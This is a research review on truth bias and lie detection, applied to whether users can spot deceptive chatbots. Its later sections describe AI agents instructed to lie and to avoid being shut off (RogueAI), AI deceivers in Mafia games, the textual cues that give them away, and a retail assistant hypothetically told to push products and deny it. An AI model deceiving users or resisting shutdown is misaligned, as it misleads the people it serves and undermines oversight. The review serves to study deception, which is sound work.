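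Even where distraction increases belief, it may not show whether people believed the claim before they were distracted. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a strong version of the Spinozan view, most fully in Mandelbaum (2014), in which people cannot entertain a proposition without believing it. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, replies that a person might stay neutral about a claim until attention runs short, and only then believe it by default. The interruption experiments would give the same results in either case.

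Another criticism is that the sentences were uninformative when false. Someone who learns that "a twyrin is a doctor" is false still doesn't know what a twyrin is, but someone who learns that it is false that a man "thinks that things turn out for the best" can infer that he is a pessimist. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used this more informative kind of statement in 2005. As Peters describes their experiment, participants saw a face with a statement about the person, marked as true, marked as false or unmarked, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was an English word. They recognised "optimist" faster after a statement marked true than after an unmarked one. If people automatically accepted everything they read, they should have recognised it equally fast after both.

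Most of the critics' studies present lists of unrelated sentences. Pantazi and colleagues found that truth bias was weaker when the statements came in a list than when they formed a story. A chatbot's answer is usually connected prose, so experiments with lists may underestimate how much of it people accept as true.

### ALIED: an informed guess about the setting

Chris Street, a psychologist who studies how people judge lies, denies that belief is a default. In his "adaptive lie detector" account (Street, 2015, *ALIED*), people prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail in it. Such evidence is usually poor, so they fall back on what they know about the setting, for example that friends are mostly honest or that salespeople often are not. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so this knowledge usually favours belief, which researchers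 record as truth bias. Where people expect lies, the same process should produce a bias towards disbelief. Street cites police officers, who expect suspects to lie and tend to judge statements as lies. He also cites an experiment in which truth bias shrank when participants could answer "unsure", as one would expect if some "truth" verdicts had been guesses.

*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) tested the account on 80 people, who judged whether players of a trivia game were honest when they denied cheating. The players were fictitious, so the researchers could set how useful each clue was. A participant might learn over 40 trials that players who spoke in a higher voice told the truth 80 per cent of the time, while players who paused in mid-sentence told it 50 per cent of the time, which made pausing useless as a clue. The researchers then told some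 participants that the game was easy, so few players had needed to cheat, and told the others that it was so hard that most must have cheated. When the clue was useless, participants who thought the game was easy called 67 per cent of players honest, compared with 41 per cent among those who thought it was hard. The gap narrowed as the clues became more informative.

The researchers describe this trade-off with Bayes' rule. Let v be the share of players showing a given clue who told the truth, and s the share of honest players that the setting suggests. The predicted share of "truth" verdicts is then:

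v × s / [v × s + (1 − v) × (1 − s)]

They estimated s at about 0.6 for the easy game, which makes it 0.4 for the hard one. With a useless clue (v = 0.5), the formula gives 60 and 40 per cent, a gap of 20 points. With a good clue (v = 0.8), it gives about 86 and 73 per cent, a gap of 13 points. A simpler rule, in which people use either the clue or the setting but not both, fitted the data nearly as well.

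The experiment shows that truth bias can reverse, which counts against the view that it is fixed. It counts less against truth-default theory, because Street and colleagues gave participants a reason to expect lies and then asked for a verdict on every player, so participants had left the default state before they made any judgements. The experiment had no group that was told nothing about the game's difficulty. The researchers suspect that such a group would have behaved like the people who thought the game was easy, and Levine would expect the same.

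Levine's participants still showed truth bias after a warning. Street suggests this may be because they combined their suspicion with a general belief that people are honest. His more basic complaint about truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. Whatever leads someone to call a message a lie can be described afterwards as a trigger, which makes the theory hard to refute.

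The two accounts do disagree about accuracy. In Levine's experiments, people judged more accurately as the share of honest messages rose. Street predicts the opposite when people expect lies, because they would then be right more often as lies became more common. Experiments in which participants keep their ordinary expectation of honesty cannot settle this disagreement. Street and Richardson came closer in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* by telling people that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of speakers would be truthful and recording their judgements moment by moment. The expectation affected judgements early, while the speaker was still talking, so these listeners do not seem to have started from belief and adjusted later. But they too knew that their task was to spot lies.

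### Epistemic vigilance: checking claims and speakers

Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that communication could not have lasted if listeners were easy to exploit, because exploited listeners would have stopped listening. They think people evolved ways to check what they hear. People compare a claim with what they already believe, and they keep track of which speakers are competent and mean them well. Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He cites the poor record of propaganda and advertising at changing minds, and concludes that people are much less gullible than most of us think.

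Some of the best evidence for automatic checking comes from experiments by Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009), which Peters describes in his case against the Spinozan view. They repeated Gilbert's distraction procedure with claims about which people already had firm beliefs, such as "Soft soap is edible". Distraction did not lead participants to accept the false claims. In another experiment, a three-word sentence appeared one word at a time, and participants had only to judge whether the last word was spelled correctly. They were faster and more accurate when a true sentence ended in a correctly spelled word, or a false sentence in a misspelled one. They had apparently registered whether the sentence was true without being asked to, even though each word was on screen for little more than half a second at most.

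How plausible a claim sounds affects whether people take it to be true, even when they have no firm knowledge of the subject. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Participants mistook plausible false claims for true ones more often than they mistook plausible true claims for false ones, but the pattern reversed for implausible claims. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, examined why, with 328 participants and claims such as "In France, you can marry a dead person" (which is true). Their main preregistered test of the pattern was not statistically significant, though they report a replication overall. They attribute the effect partly to guessing, as people who had forgotten whether a claim was true tended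 to answer according to how plausible it sounded. But people remembered the answer better when it had surprised them.

Checking of this kind catches only what conflicts with something the listener already believes. A student is unlikely to believe anything that contradicts an invented journal article with a sensible title, so a vigilant student may accept it as readily as one in Levine's default state. The format of an answer may also weaken the check. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports an experiment in which 405 people rated two true and two false health texts. They generally found the true texts more credible. But they found the false ones, which promoted urine therapy and denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication, more credible as a ChatGPT conversation than as an online article. Presenting the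 false texts as a forum discussion had a similar effect, so the cause cannot simply be trust in machines. The experiment used only two false texts, so it is hard to say how general the result is.

### Levine's replies and the dispute over distrust

Levine agrees that knowledge helps people catch lies. *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) reports his summary of several experiments in which useful background about a case raised accuracy to as much as 75 per cent. In another experiment, students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69 per cent when the interviews they judged were about issues on their own campus. He and the vigilance theorists disagree about whether people use what they know without prompting. Levine ran an experiment with Pete Blair and a colleague in which, according to Street, background information about a crime improved lie detection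 only if the researchers encouraged participants to pay attention to it.

Richter's spelling experiment is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to point the other way. People can notice that a claim is false without suspecting the speaker of deception. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that soft soap is edible may assume it is a mistake and still trust the rest. Vigilance about claims could therefore be common even if, as Levine holds, people rarely think about deception.

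Levine and Marielle Stel's team also disagree about whether deliberate thought helps people tell lies from truth. In the team's studies, distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as much more deceitful than liars (by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in the other), whereas trusting participants correctly rated liars as more deceitful, by 1.07. Stel's team concluded that deliberate thought may hinder people in recognising honesty, while intuition may help. Levine replies that even people trained to watch for the wrong signs do not score below chance.

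He attributes the reversal to an unrepresentative set of speakers, and he extends this explanation to when intuition works in general. Intuitive judgements follow a speaker's overall manner, so they work well only with speakers who look as honest as they are. Deliberate thought helps when listeners can test what the speaker says against facts or motives. This account explains the conflicting findings on intuition better than a general rule that distrust backfires. If it also applies to text, intuition would help little with a chatbot that writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, and users would do better to check the content.

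A broader objection to nearly all of this research is that participants lose nothing by believing, for example, that a twyrin is a doctor. They might check more carefully if a mistake could lose them money or harm their health. If so, laboratory tasks exaggerate belief. Levine thinks the tasks understate it, because asking about honesty itself triggers suspicion. Both effects may be real. Clare's job-interview study does not support the objection, but the students in it stood to lose nothing themselves if the applicant fooled them. A convincing test would give participants something to lose if they were deceived and would not mention honesty until they had acted.

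### What the accounts predict when the speaker is a machine

Suppose that a chatbot tells a user something false. The accounts lead to different expectations about which users will believe it.

| Account | If the user is distracted | If the user expects chatbots to mislead | If the user knows the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Little change, since an attentive user would not have considered deception either | Belief continues unless the expectation comes to mind strongly enough to act as a trigger | Suspicion of the chatbot only if the conflict with known facts acts as a trigger |
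| Spinozan view | More belief in false claims, but not in true ones | Belief at first, then rejection if the user has attention to spare | Belief at first, then rejection if the user has attention to spare |
| ALIED | No definite prediction | Less belief, most of all where the answer itself offers no good clue | The user's knowledge outweighs expectations about chatbots |
| Epistemic vigilance | Little change where the user has firm beliefs | Less belief, especially if the chatbot has been wrong before | Quick rejection of the false claim |

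Under ALIED, whether people believe machines more or less than they believe each other depends on what they expect. A user who thinks of software as impartial should believe a chatbot more readily than a salesman, while a user who has read about chatbots inventing references should believe it less. Under truth-default theory, a user can have a low opinion of chatbots and still never think of it while reading an answer, much like the voters who watched a candidate they distrusted.

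The accounts also differ in what they imply about how users treat honest answers. Under ALIED, a user who comes to expect deception will doubt true and false answers alike if nothing in the answers distinguishes them. This changes response bias but not discernment. Knowledge of the subject should improve discernment, because it gives the user reason to doubt only the false answers. If the Spinozan view is right, distraction reduces discernment, because a distracted user still accepts true answers but stops rejecting false ones.

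In some situations, all four theories predict the same behaviour. For example, a hurried customer who knows little about laptops and assumes that a shop's AI assistant is neutral would believe its recommendation under any of them. Experiments can distinguish the theories only if they vary the user's attention, expectations or knowledge.

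## What makes people suspicious, and how much of it a chatbot gives away

On Levine's account, a user will not start to consider that a chatbot might mislead them until something triggers the thought. Levine's 2014 paper lists five triggers: an apparent motive for deception, a manner that seems dishonest, a message that contradicts itself, a message that contradicts what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. These come from research on conversations between people, and chatbot users will usually encounter them in a weaker form or not at all.

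### An apparent motive

Some of the best evidence on motive comes from an experiment, described in Graham's *Deception detection research*, that gave students a real chance to cheat. Levine and two colleagues paired each student with a partner, secretly a research assistant, for a trivia game with cash prizes. When the experimenter left the room for an apparent emergency, the partner suggested looking up the answers in a folder. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it in a recorded interview. The researchers also got seven students who had not cheated to record false confessions.

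When 127 other students watched 27 of the recordings, they believed 95 per cent of the true confessions and 88 per cent of the false ones, but only 56 per cent of the honest denials and 47 per cent of the lying ones. People have an obvious reason to deny cheating and no obvious reason to admit to something they did not do, so the viewers doubted the denials. But innocent students also wanted to be cleared, so viewers could not use this motive to pick out the lying denials. Their d′ for telling honest denials from lying ones works out at about 0.23, much the same as in the average laboratory study.

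Knowing a speaker's motive helps people detect lies far more when motives differ between speakers. *Lie detection in everyday life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) cites an experiment in which observers who only watched the speakers were right 51 per cent of the time. Observers who learned only whether each speaker had an incentive to lie were right 97 per cent of the time. Those who had both kinds of information were right 76 per cent of the time, apparently because watching the speakers distracted them from the better clue.

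Chatbot users rarely have that better clue, because they can't see the system's instructions or training. A customer can guess that a shop wants to sell laptops, but that gives them no more reason to doubt one of its chatbot's recommendations than another. A general-purpose chatbot has no visible stake in most of the questions people ask it. Sycophancy is especially hard to recognise from motive, because users who get the answer they hoped for have little reason to wonder why.

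### A manner that seems dishonest

Levine and his colleagues found that 11 features of a speaker's manner together determine how honest they seem. People believe speakers who are confident, friendly and engaged and who give plausible explanations. They doubt speakers who avoid eye contact, hesitate, fidget, look tense, speak in an uncertain tone, use uncertain words or change their manner partway through. Because these features are a poor guide to honesty, Levine could make viewers very accurate or very inaccurate by selecting recordings in which the speakers' manner matched or contradicted their actual honesty.

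A text chat has no eye contact, fidgeting or tone of voice. The remaining cues mostly favour the chatbot, which by default writes fluently, politely and with apparent interest, and explains itself at length. In Levine's terms, it has an honest demeanour whatever it tells the user. There is also no chatbot equivalent of the few people who blush or burst out laughing when they lie.

Two recent studies suggest that these features affect users. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Some participants had a warm chatbot and others a neutral one. All could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on attitudes they brought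 with them, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself, with some people checking every answer and others none. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones.

Both studies were about errors, and neither gave the chatbot a reason to mislead. But they show that warmth and ready explanations, which make human liars believable, can also make a chatbot's false answers more believable.

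### Contradictions

Levine's paper cites experiments on motive, manner and warnings, but none in which a speaker's self-contradiction made listeners suspicious. It also rates consistency within a message as generally less useful than consistency with outside facts, which makes sense, since someone who prepares a lie can keep it consistent.

Chatbot users respond to contradictions they notice, but contradictions are hard to notice in a lot of text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had AI agents play Mafia, a party game in which two players secretly work against the rest, and compared the transcripts with those of people playing online. The agents averaged 110 words a message, compared with 6 for the people. The agents also sent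 more messages, so their games ran to roughly 29,500 words each, versus about 430 for the human games. Ordinary chats are shorter, but to notice a contradiction a user would still have to remember what the chatbot wrote days earlier.

Conflict with known facts is a more reliable clue, and background knowledge considerably improved lie detection in Levine's experiments. But people often consult a chatbot because they lack that knowledge. One of Yazan and colleagues' questions was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The wrong answer was Venezuela and the right one was Colombia, and few people would know enough to object to either.

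Users can look for the missing facts. In that experiment, people who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who searched the web did not. Participants chose where to look, so this may reflect differences between the people rather than the quality of the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones, so the sources improved people's judgment rather than just making them more suspicious.

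### A warning from a third party

A warning reduces truth bias, as Levine found early on, but does not eliminate it. Someone dealing with a dishonest colleague may get a warning from another. A chatbot conversation usually has no witnesses, so the warning has to come from outside it, perhaps from a news story or a product label.

Information from an outsider can make people reconsider what they have already seen. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages with a human partner and an AI partner for seven days and came to trust the AI more. A few briefly doubted that it was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly picked it out. They only had to choose between two partners, and they were identifying a machine rather than a lie. Still,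 most of them evidently had useful clues that they had not put together on their own.

### How people find out about lies

A trigger can also come long after the conversation. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie someone had told them and how they had found out. According to Graham, 32 per cent had learned of it from a third party, 18 per cent from physical evidence and 14 per cent from a confession. Another 31 per cent described a combination of methods. Only 2 per cent cited the liar's behaviour alone, and students caught just three lies on the spot that way. They discovered most of the lies more than a day later.

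Park and colleagues cautioned against putting much weight on the exact percentages, because neither the students nor the lies were a random sample. The students could also describe only lies they had discovered. And they were asked how they found out about the lie, which is a later stage than first suspecting it. Students mention behaviour much more often when researchers ask what made them suspicious. A friend's odd manner may therefore prompt a student to look into something, and a photograph or a confession may then reveal the lie.

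Sánchez and colleagues reduced the reliance on memory by having 25 students report lies as they detected them over ten weeks. The students reported 67 lies. They discovered 61 per cent without suspecting anything beforehand, mostly through evidence, their own knowledge or other people. They caught 43 per cent within ten minutes, so long delays were less common than in the 2002 study. Counting four students who said they had found no lies, the average was about one detected lie per person every four weeks, which is probably far fewer than they heard.

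Few of these ways of discovering a lie are available in a private chat. Third parties can contradict a human liar because they know the liar or saw what happened, but a chatbot's user may be the only person who has read the conversation. Physical evidence can expose some false claims. The customer who bought a laptop on the assistant's advice will notice when the battery dies after five hours, though they may blame the manufacturer. But they can't tell from the laptop that the assistant recommended it for its profit margin.

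Confession is not much help either. A user can ask the assistant whether it has instructions to favour certain products, but the retailer may have instructed it to deny this. Even an admission would be weak evidence, since a sycophantic chatbot might agree with a false accusation. Unlike most people who hear a lie, the user has a written record of the conversation, but they need some reason to go back and check it.

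### Interrogating two chatbots

People who are already suspicious might still pick up something from the conversation. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detective game at an Italian science festival. The player read about an incident, such as an insulting email sent from the festival's own account, then asked two AI agents up to four questions each and "shut off" the one they suspected of lying. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was instructed always to tell the truth, and the other was allowed but not required to lie. The player knew that one of them might be lying. Both agents were instructed to avoid being shut off, so the player could not tell them apart by their apparent motives.

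Over three days, visitors started 467 games and finished 415, in which they asked 1,876 questions. They identified the deceiver in 235 games, or 56.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is unlikely to be luck, but the advantage is small. Accuracy was 59.9 per cent for the email case, 55.4 per cent for a theft of bank passwords and 46.7 per cent for a case in which the deceiver impersonated a superhero, although these differences could be due to chance. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time, so asking more questions did not help.

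Truth bias could not affect these scores, because players had to accuse one of the two agents. The result can therefore be converted directly into discernment, using the standard formula for a choice between two options:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

This gives a d′ of about 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging other people, even though the players had been warned and could ask questions.

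The answers did contain clues. The deceptive agent wrote slightly less, hedged more and replied with a question three times as often.

| Average per answer | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers that hedge ("perhaps", "I'm not sure") | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Candussio and colleagues built a simple statistical model from these clues and the use of ellipses, and it identified the deceiver in 75.6 per cent of games (a d′ of about 1). They take the gap of 19 percentage points between the model and the players as evidence that the players missed a reliable signal.

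The comparison puts the players at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers fitted the model to games in which they already knew who the deceiver was, then tested it on other games. The players, who were festival visitors, had only a few answers to go on and learned the truth only after choosing. The model's strongest clue was the questions the agent asked the player, followed by hedging, and its weakest was length. Always accusing the agent that wrote less would have been right 60.8 per cent of the time, about four points better than the players, though that difference could be chance.

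The game may also have produced the clues. In all three cases, the deceiver had instructions to divert the conversation if the player asked about a key part of the incident, and replying with a question is an easy way to do that. A shopping assistant with instructions to push an expensive laptop has nothing to avoid, so it could answer directly, without hedging, and at greater length than usual. The experiment shows that people can overlook traces of deception in a chatbot's text, but other deceptive chatbots may not leave the same traces.

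The players' own strategies did not work either. In about 65 per cent of games, they put largely the same questions to both agents, with no clear effect on accuracy. In 43 per cent, they asked about specific facts of the case, and they were right in 52.8 per cent of those games, compared with 59.5 per cent of the others. In 37 per cent, they accused an agent directly, and they were right in 50.6 per cent of those games, compared with 60.2 per cent of the others. An accusation may have given the deceiver a chance to deny it convincingly, or players may have resorted to accusations when they had no better idea.

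Levine's theory may explain why factual questions failed. Facts expose a lie when the listener can compare them with the speaker's claims, but the players had no server logs or witnesses to consult. The game removed almost all the ways the students in the 2002 study had discovered lies. In the password case, even the truthful agent was supposed to mention an embarrassing shutdown only if the player asked about the right period, so an honest answer could seem evasive.

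All the games were in Italian and used a single model that newer ones have since surpassed. The players were people who chose to stop at the stand, and they had nothing to gain or lose from their verdict. They knew that half of the agents were deceptive, which is very different from ordinary use. Higher stakes might make people try harder, but it is unclear what extra effort would achieve without outside evidence.

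Kao and colleagues' Mafia games allow a comparison between AI and human deceivers, with another AI model as the judge. The judge named at least one of the two secret players in 52.3 per cent of the AI transcripts and 58.6 per cent of the human ones. The games had different numbers of players, so random guessing would have scored 37.8 per cent on the AI transcripts and 40.3 per cent on the human ones. Allowing for this reduces the difference from about six points to about four. With only 35 AI games and 28 human ones, this is weak evidence that AI deceivers are harder to spot, and it doesn't show what a human judge would notice.

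### The prediction for chatbots

If the theory applies to chatbots, people who have been told to be suspicious but have only the chatbot's messages to go on will struggle to tell deceptive messages from honest ones. The warning will make them doubt more of what they read, but it won't help them work out which parts to doubt. People with no warning will seldom ask themselves whether the chatbot is deceiving them, because the usual triggers for suspicion are faint or absent. People should judge better when they know the subject or have a source they can check.

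*RogueAI* supports the first part of the prediction but cannot test the second, because the game's rules stated that one agent might lie. Testing the second part requires a chatbot that misleads people who are using it for some other purpose, and a record of what they thought before anyone mentioned deception. The prediction would be wrong if many of them wondered about deception unprompted, or if forewarned users could reliably identify misleading answers from the text alone.

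## When people know they are talking to a machine

People who open a chatbot usually know that they are talking to a machine. If this knowledge made them suspicious, it would make up for some of the triggers that chatbot conversations lack. It could also make them more trusting, if they think that a machine has no reason to lie.

### Three views of how people treat machines

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. For example, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer itself asked for the rating, as if to be polite. The idea, known as "computers are social actors", is that people respond out of habit to things that use language and take turns, even if they do not believe that computers have feelings. If presuming honesty is one of these habits, it should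 extend to chatbots.

S. Shyam Sundar, also a communication researcher, proposed that people use a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which they assume a machine's output has qualities they associate with machines, such as being objective and free of emotion or self-interest. If so, people should find a chatbot more believable than a person. The shortcut would also disable the motive trigger, since someone who thinks a speaker has no interests won't look for a motive. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites some support from research on news, in which partisan Republicans rated stories and fact-checks credited to AI as less biased than those credited to people.

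Studies have found that people sometimes avoid advice from algorithms and sometimes favor it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. This becomes overtrust if the advice is poor. Both terms mainly concern whether a program is accurate, rather than whether it is honest.

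### Same words, different label

Researchers can test whether the source matters by giving everyone AI-written text and varying only what they say about its author. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Each participant discussed the belief for two rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to reduce their confidence in the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

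Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor making the model sound more human made a detectable difference. One weakness is that "expert" does not explicitly mean a person. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was still the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

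Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found much the same with a single written message. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was almost the same with the AI label as with no label. Of the participants who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, so they had not ignored the labels.

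These results rule out a large penalty for AI authorship, but not a modest one. The confidence interval for the comparison with the human label runs from 2.89 points less persuasion to 0.80 points more. At the lower end, the AI label would reduce a message's effect by nearly a third. The label was also flattering, and a plainer one might have reduced persuasion more.

Being persuaded in these two experiments was not a sign of gullibility, because Boissin and colleagues' chatbot argued against poorly supported beliefs, and Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two other experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-generated article also influenced readers' reasoning, whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

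Ballot and colleagues got a different result. They expected an AI label to make a chatbot more persuasive, partly because of the machine heuristic. Their final sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Two groups discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 over three rounds. The researchers introduced it to one group as an AI and to the other as a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). A control group chatted about the fire service instead.

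Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 with the human label, and rose by 0.8 in the control group. Participants rated partners they thought were AI as less neutral than partners they thought were human, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. This difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 points of the gap in belief. But participants rated neutrality after the discussion, so those who had changed their minds may have looked back on their partner more favourably.

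The gap may be overestimated. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, which left 182. Those who saw through the deception may have been harder to persuade, and the researchers excluded no comparable people from the AI group. If those 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the human-label average would have been about 11 points. If they had not changed their minds at all, it would have been 8.8, not far above the AI group's 7.1.

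Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health matters, which affect them personally, and that opinion of chatbots had worsened since the earlier experiment. Expertise is an unlikely explanation, because the supposed humans were not medical experts, but it may matter in other settings. *Artificial Influence?* recruited 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief, and the treated participants talked to ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the researchers presented it as a human expert, as ChatGPT or as a layperson, and its success did not depend on the source being especially credible. However, Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper from the same project, which they say found that the "human expert" label made the messages more persuasive. Both accounts could be right if the expert label helped and the machine label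 did not.

### Ratings of trust and judgements of arguments

Labeling a source as AI tends to affect what people say about it more clearly than what they do with its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but were as willing as before to use the advice.

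People also rate health information lower when it is attributed to a machine. In an online experiment in Germany, 1,059 adults read equivalent information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed either to an AI chatbot or to a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot) and more objective, and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96). This is further evidence against the machine heuristic. But the chatbot still scored well above the midpoint, and the experiment did not test whether either source changed anyone's mind about sunscreen.

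Recognising an AI does not always lower people's ratings. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), readers of AI-generated health dialogues said who they thought had taken part. Those who recognised an AI and those who thought both speakers were human rated the content about equally credible (4.11 and 4.18).

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether authorship labels affect how well people spot bad arguments. They introduced 505 Americans to logical fallacies, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant then rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers labeled them differently for different participants.

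| Stated author | Logic of flawed comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| Not stated | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about 3.84 whatever the label, but the gap between sound and flawed comments was about 1.3 points when participants thought an AI had written them and only half a point when they thought a human had. The human label seems to have made people less careful, rather than the AI label making them more careful, because participants who saw no label were just as critical as those who saw the AI label. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, in 25 minutes on average.

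This may help explain why Gallegos and colleagues found that labels had so little effect. Their messages were factual and well argued, and in Nahar and colleagues' experiment the label did not affect ratings of sound comments either. The author's identity may matter most when an argument has a flaw that a careful reader could find. However, Nahar and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for flaws, so they were more critical than most people reading the news. The researchers also did not ask whether the comments had changed participants' opinions.

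### Why people cooperate less with machines

A machine label has a stronger effect in some economic games. The best-known example is a 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each earns most by defecting while the other cooperates. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and told the other half the opposite.

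Participants cooperated slightly more with actual bots (46 per cent of the time) than with actual humans (41 per cent), because the bots were better at sustaining cooperation. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. This difference was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted throughout the game, however the partner behaved. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had no effect. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "people just stuck to their prejudice" (*People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*).

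Defection does not necessarily show distrust, because a player may defect either because they expect their partner to defect or because they are happy to exploit a partner who cooperates. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game to separate the two reasons. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

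The first player must trust the second to hand over the decision, and Americans trusted an AI about as often as a human (78 and 74 per cent). The second player does not need this trust, because the first has already cooperated. Yet in that role only 34 per cent of Americans chose the fair split with an AI, compared with 75 per cent with a human. Those who exploited an AI reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. In Japan, 56 per cent of second players chose the fair split with an AI, not significantly fewer than the 66 per cent who did so with a human, and those who exploited an AI reported more guilt (2.5).

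The Americans evidently thought it was acceptable to cheat the AI, although they did not think it would cheat them. Similarly, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an experiment with 1,198 people that they treated a machine much more generously when they knew a person would receive its winnings.

Believing a chatbot is more like the first player's decision in these games, in which someone relies on a partner and may suffer for it. Nobody gains at a chatbot's expense by disbelieving it, so low cooperation with machines is weak evidence that people doubt what machines tell them.

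Later work with language models has also found that people do not always cooperate more with partners they trust more. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma, with a chat before each round. Participants knew whether their partners were machines. They cooperated as much with AI agents instructed to be fair as people did with each other, but less with agents instructed to be selfish or always helpful. They rated the helpful agents as more trustworthy than human partners but broke promises to them more often.

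Whether the penalty persists depends on the game. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that in all five of its games, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. But in the group games of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether a member was labeled an AI.

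### Whether people think a machine can lie

People seem to think machines can lie, so they could be suspicious of a chatbot's motives. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer asked people to judge stories in which a robot or a human said something untrue in order to deceive. Participants were about as willing with the robot as with the human to see an intention to deceive, call the statement a lie and assign blame.

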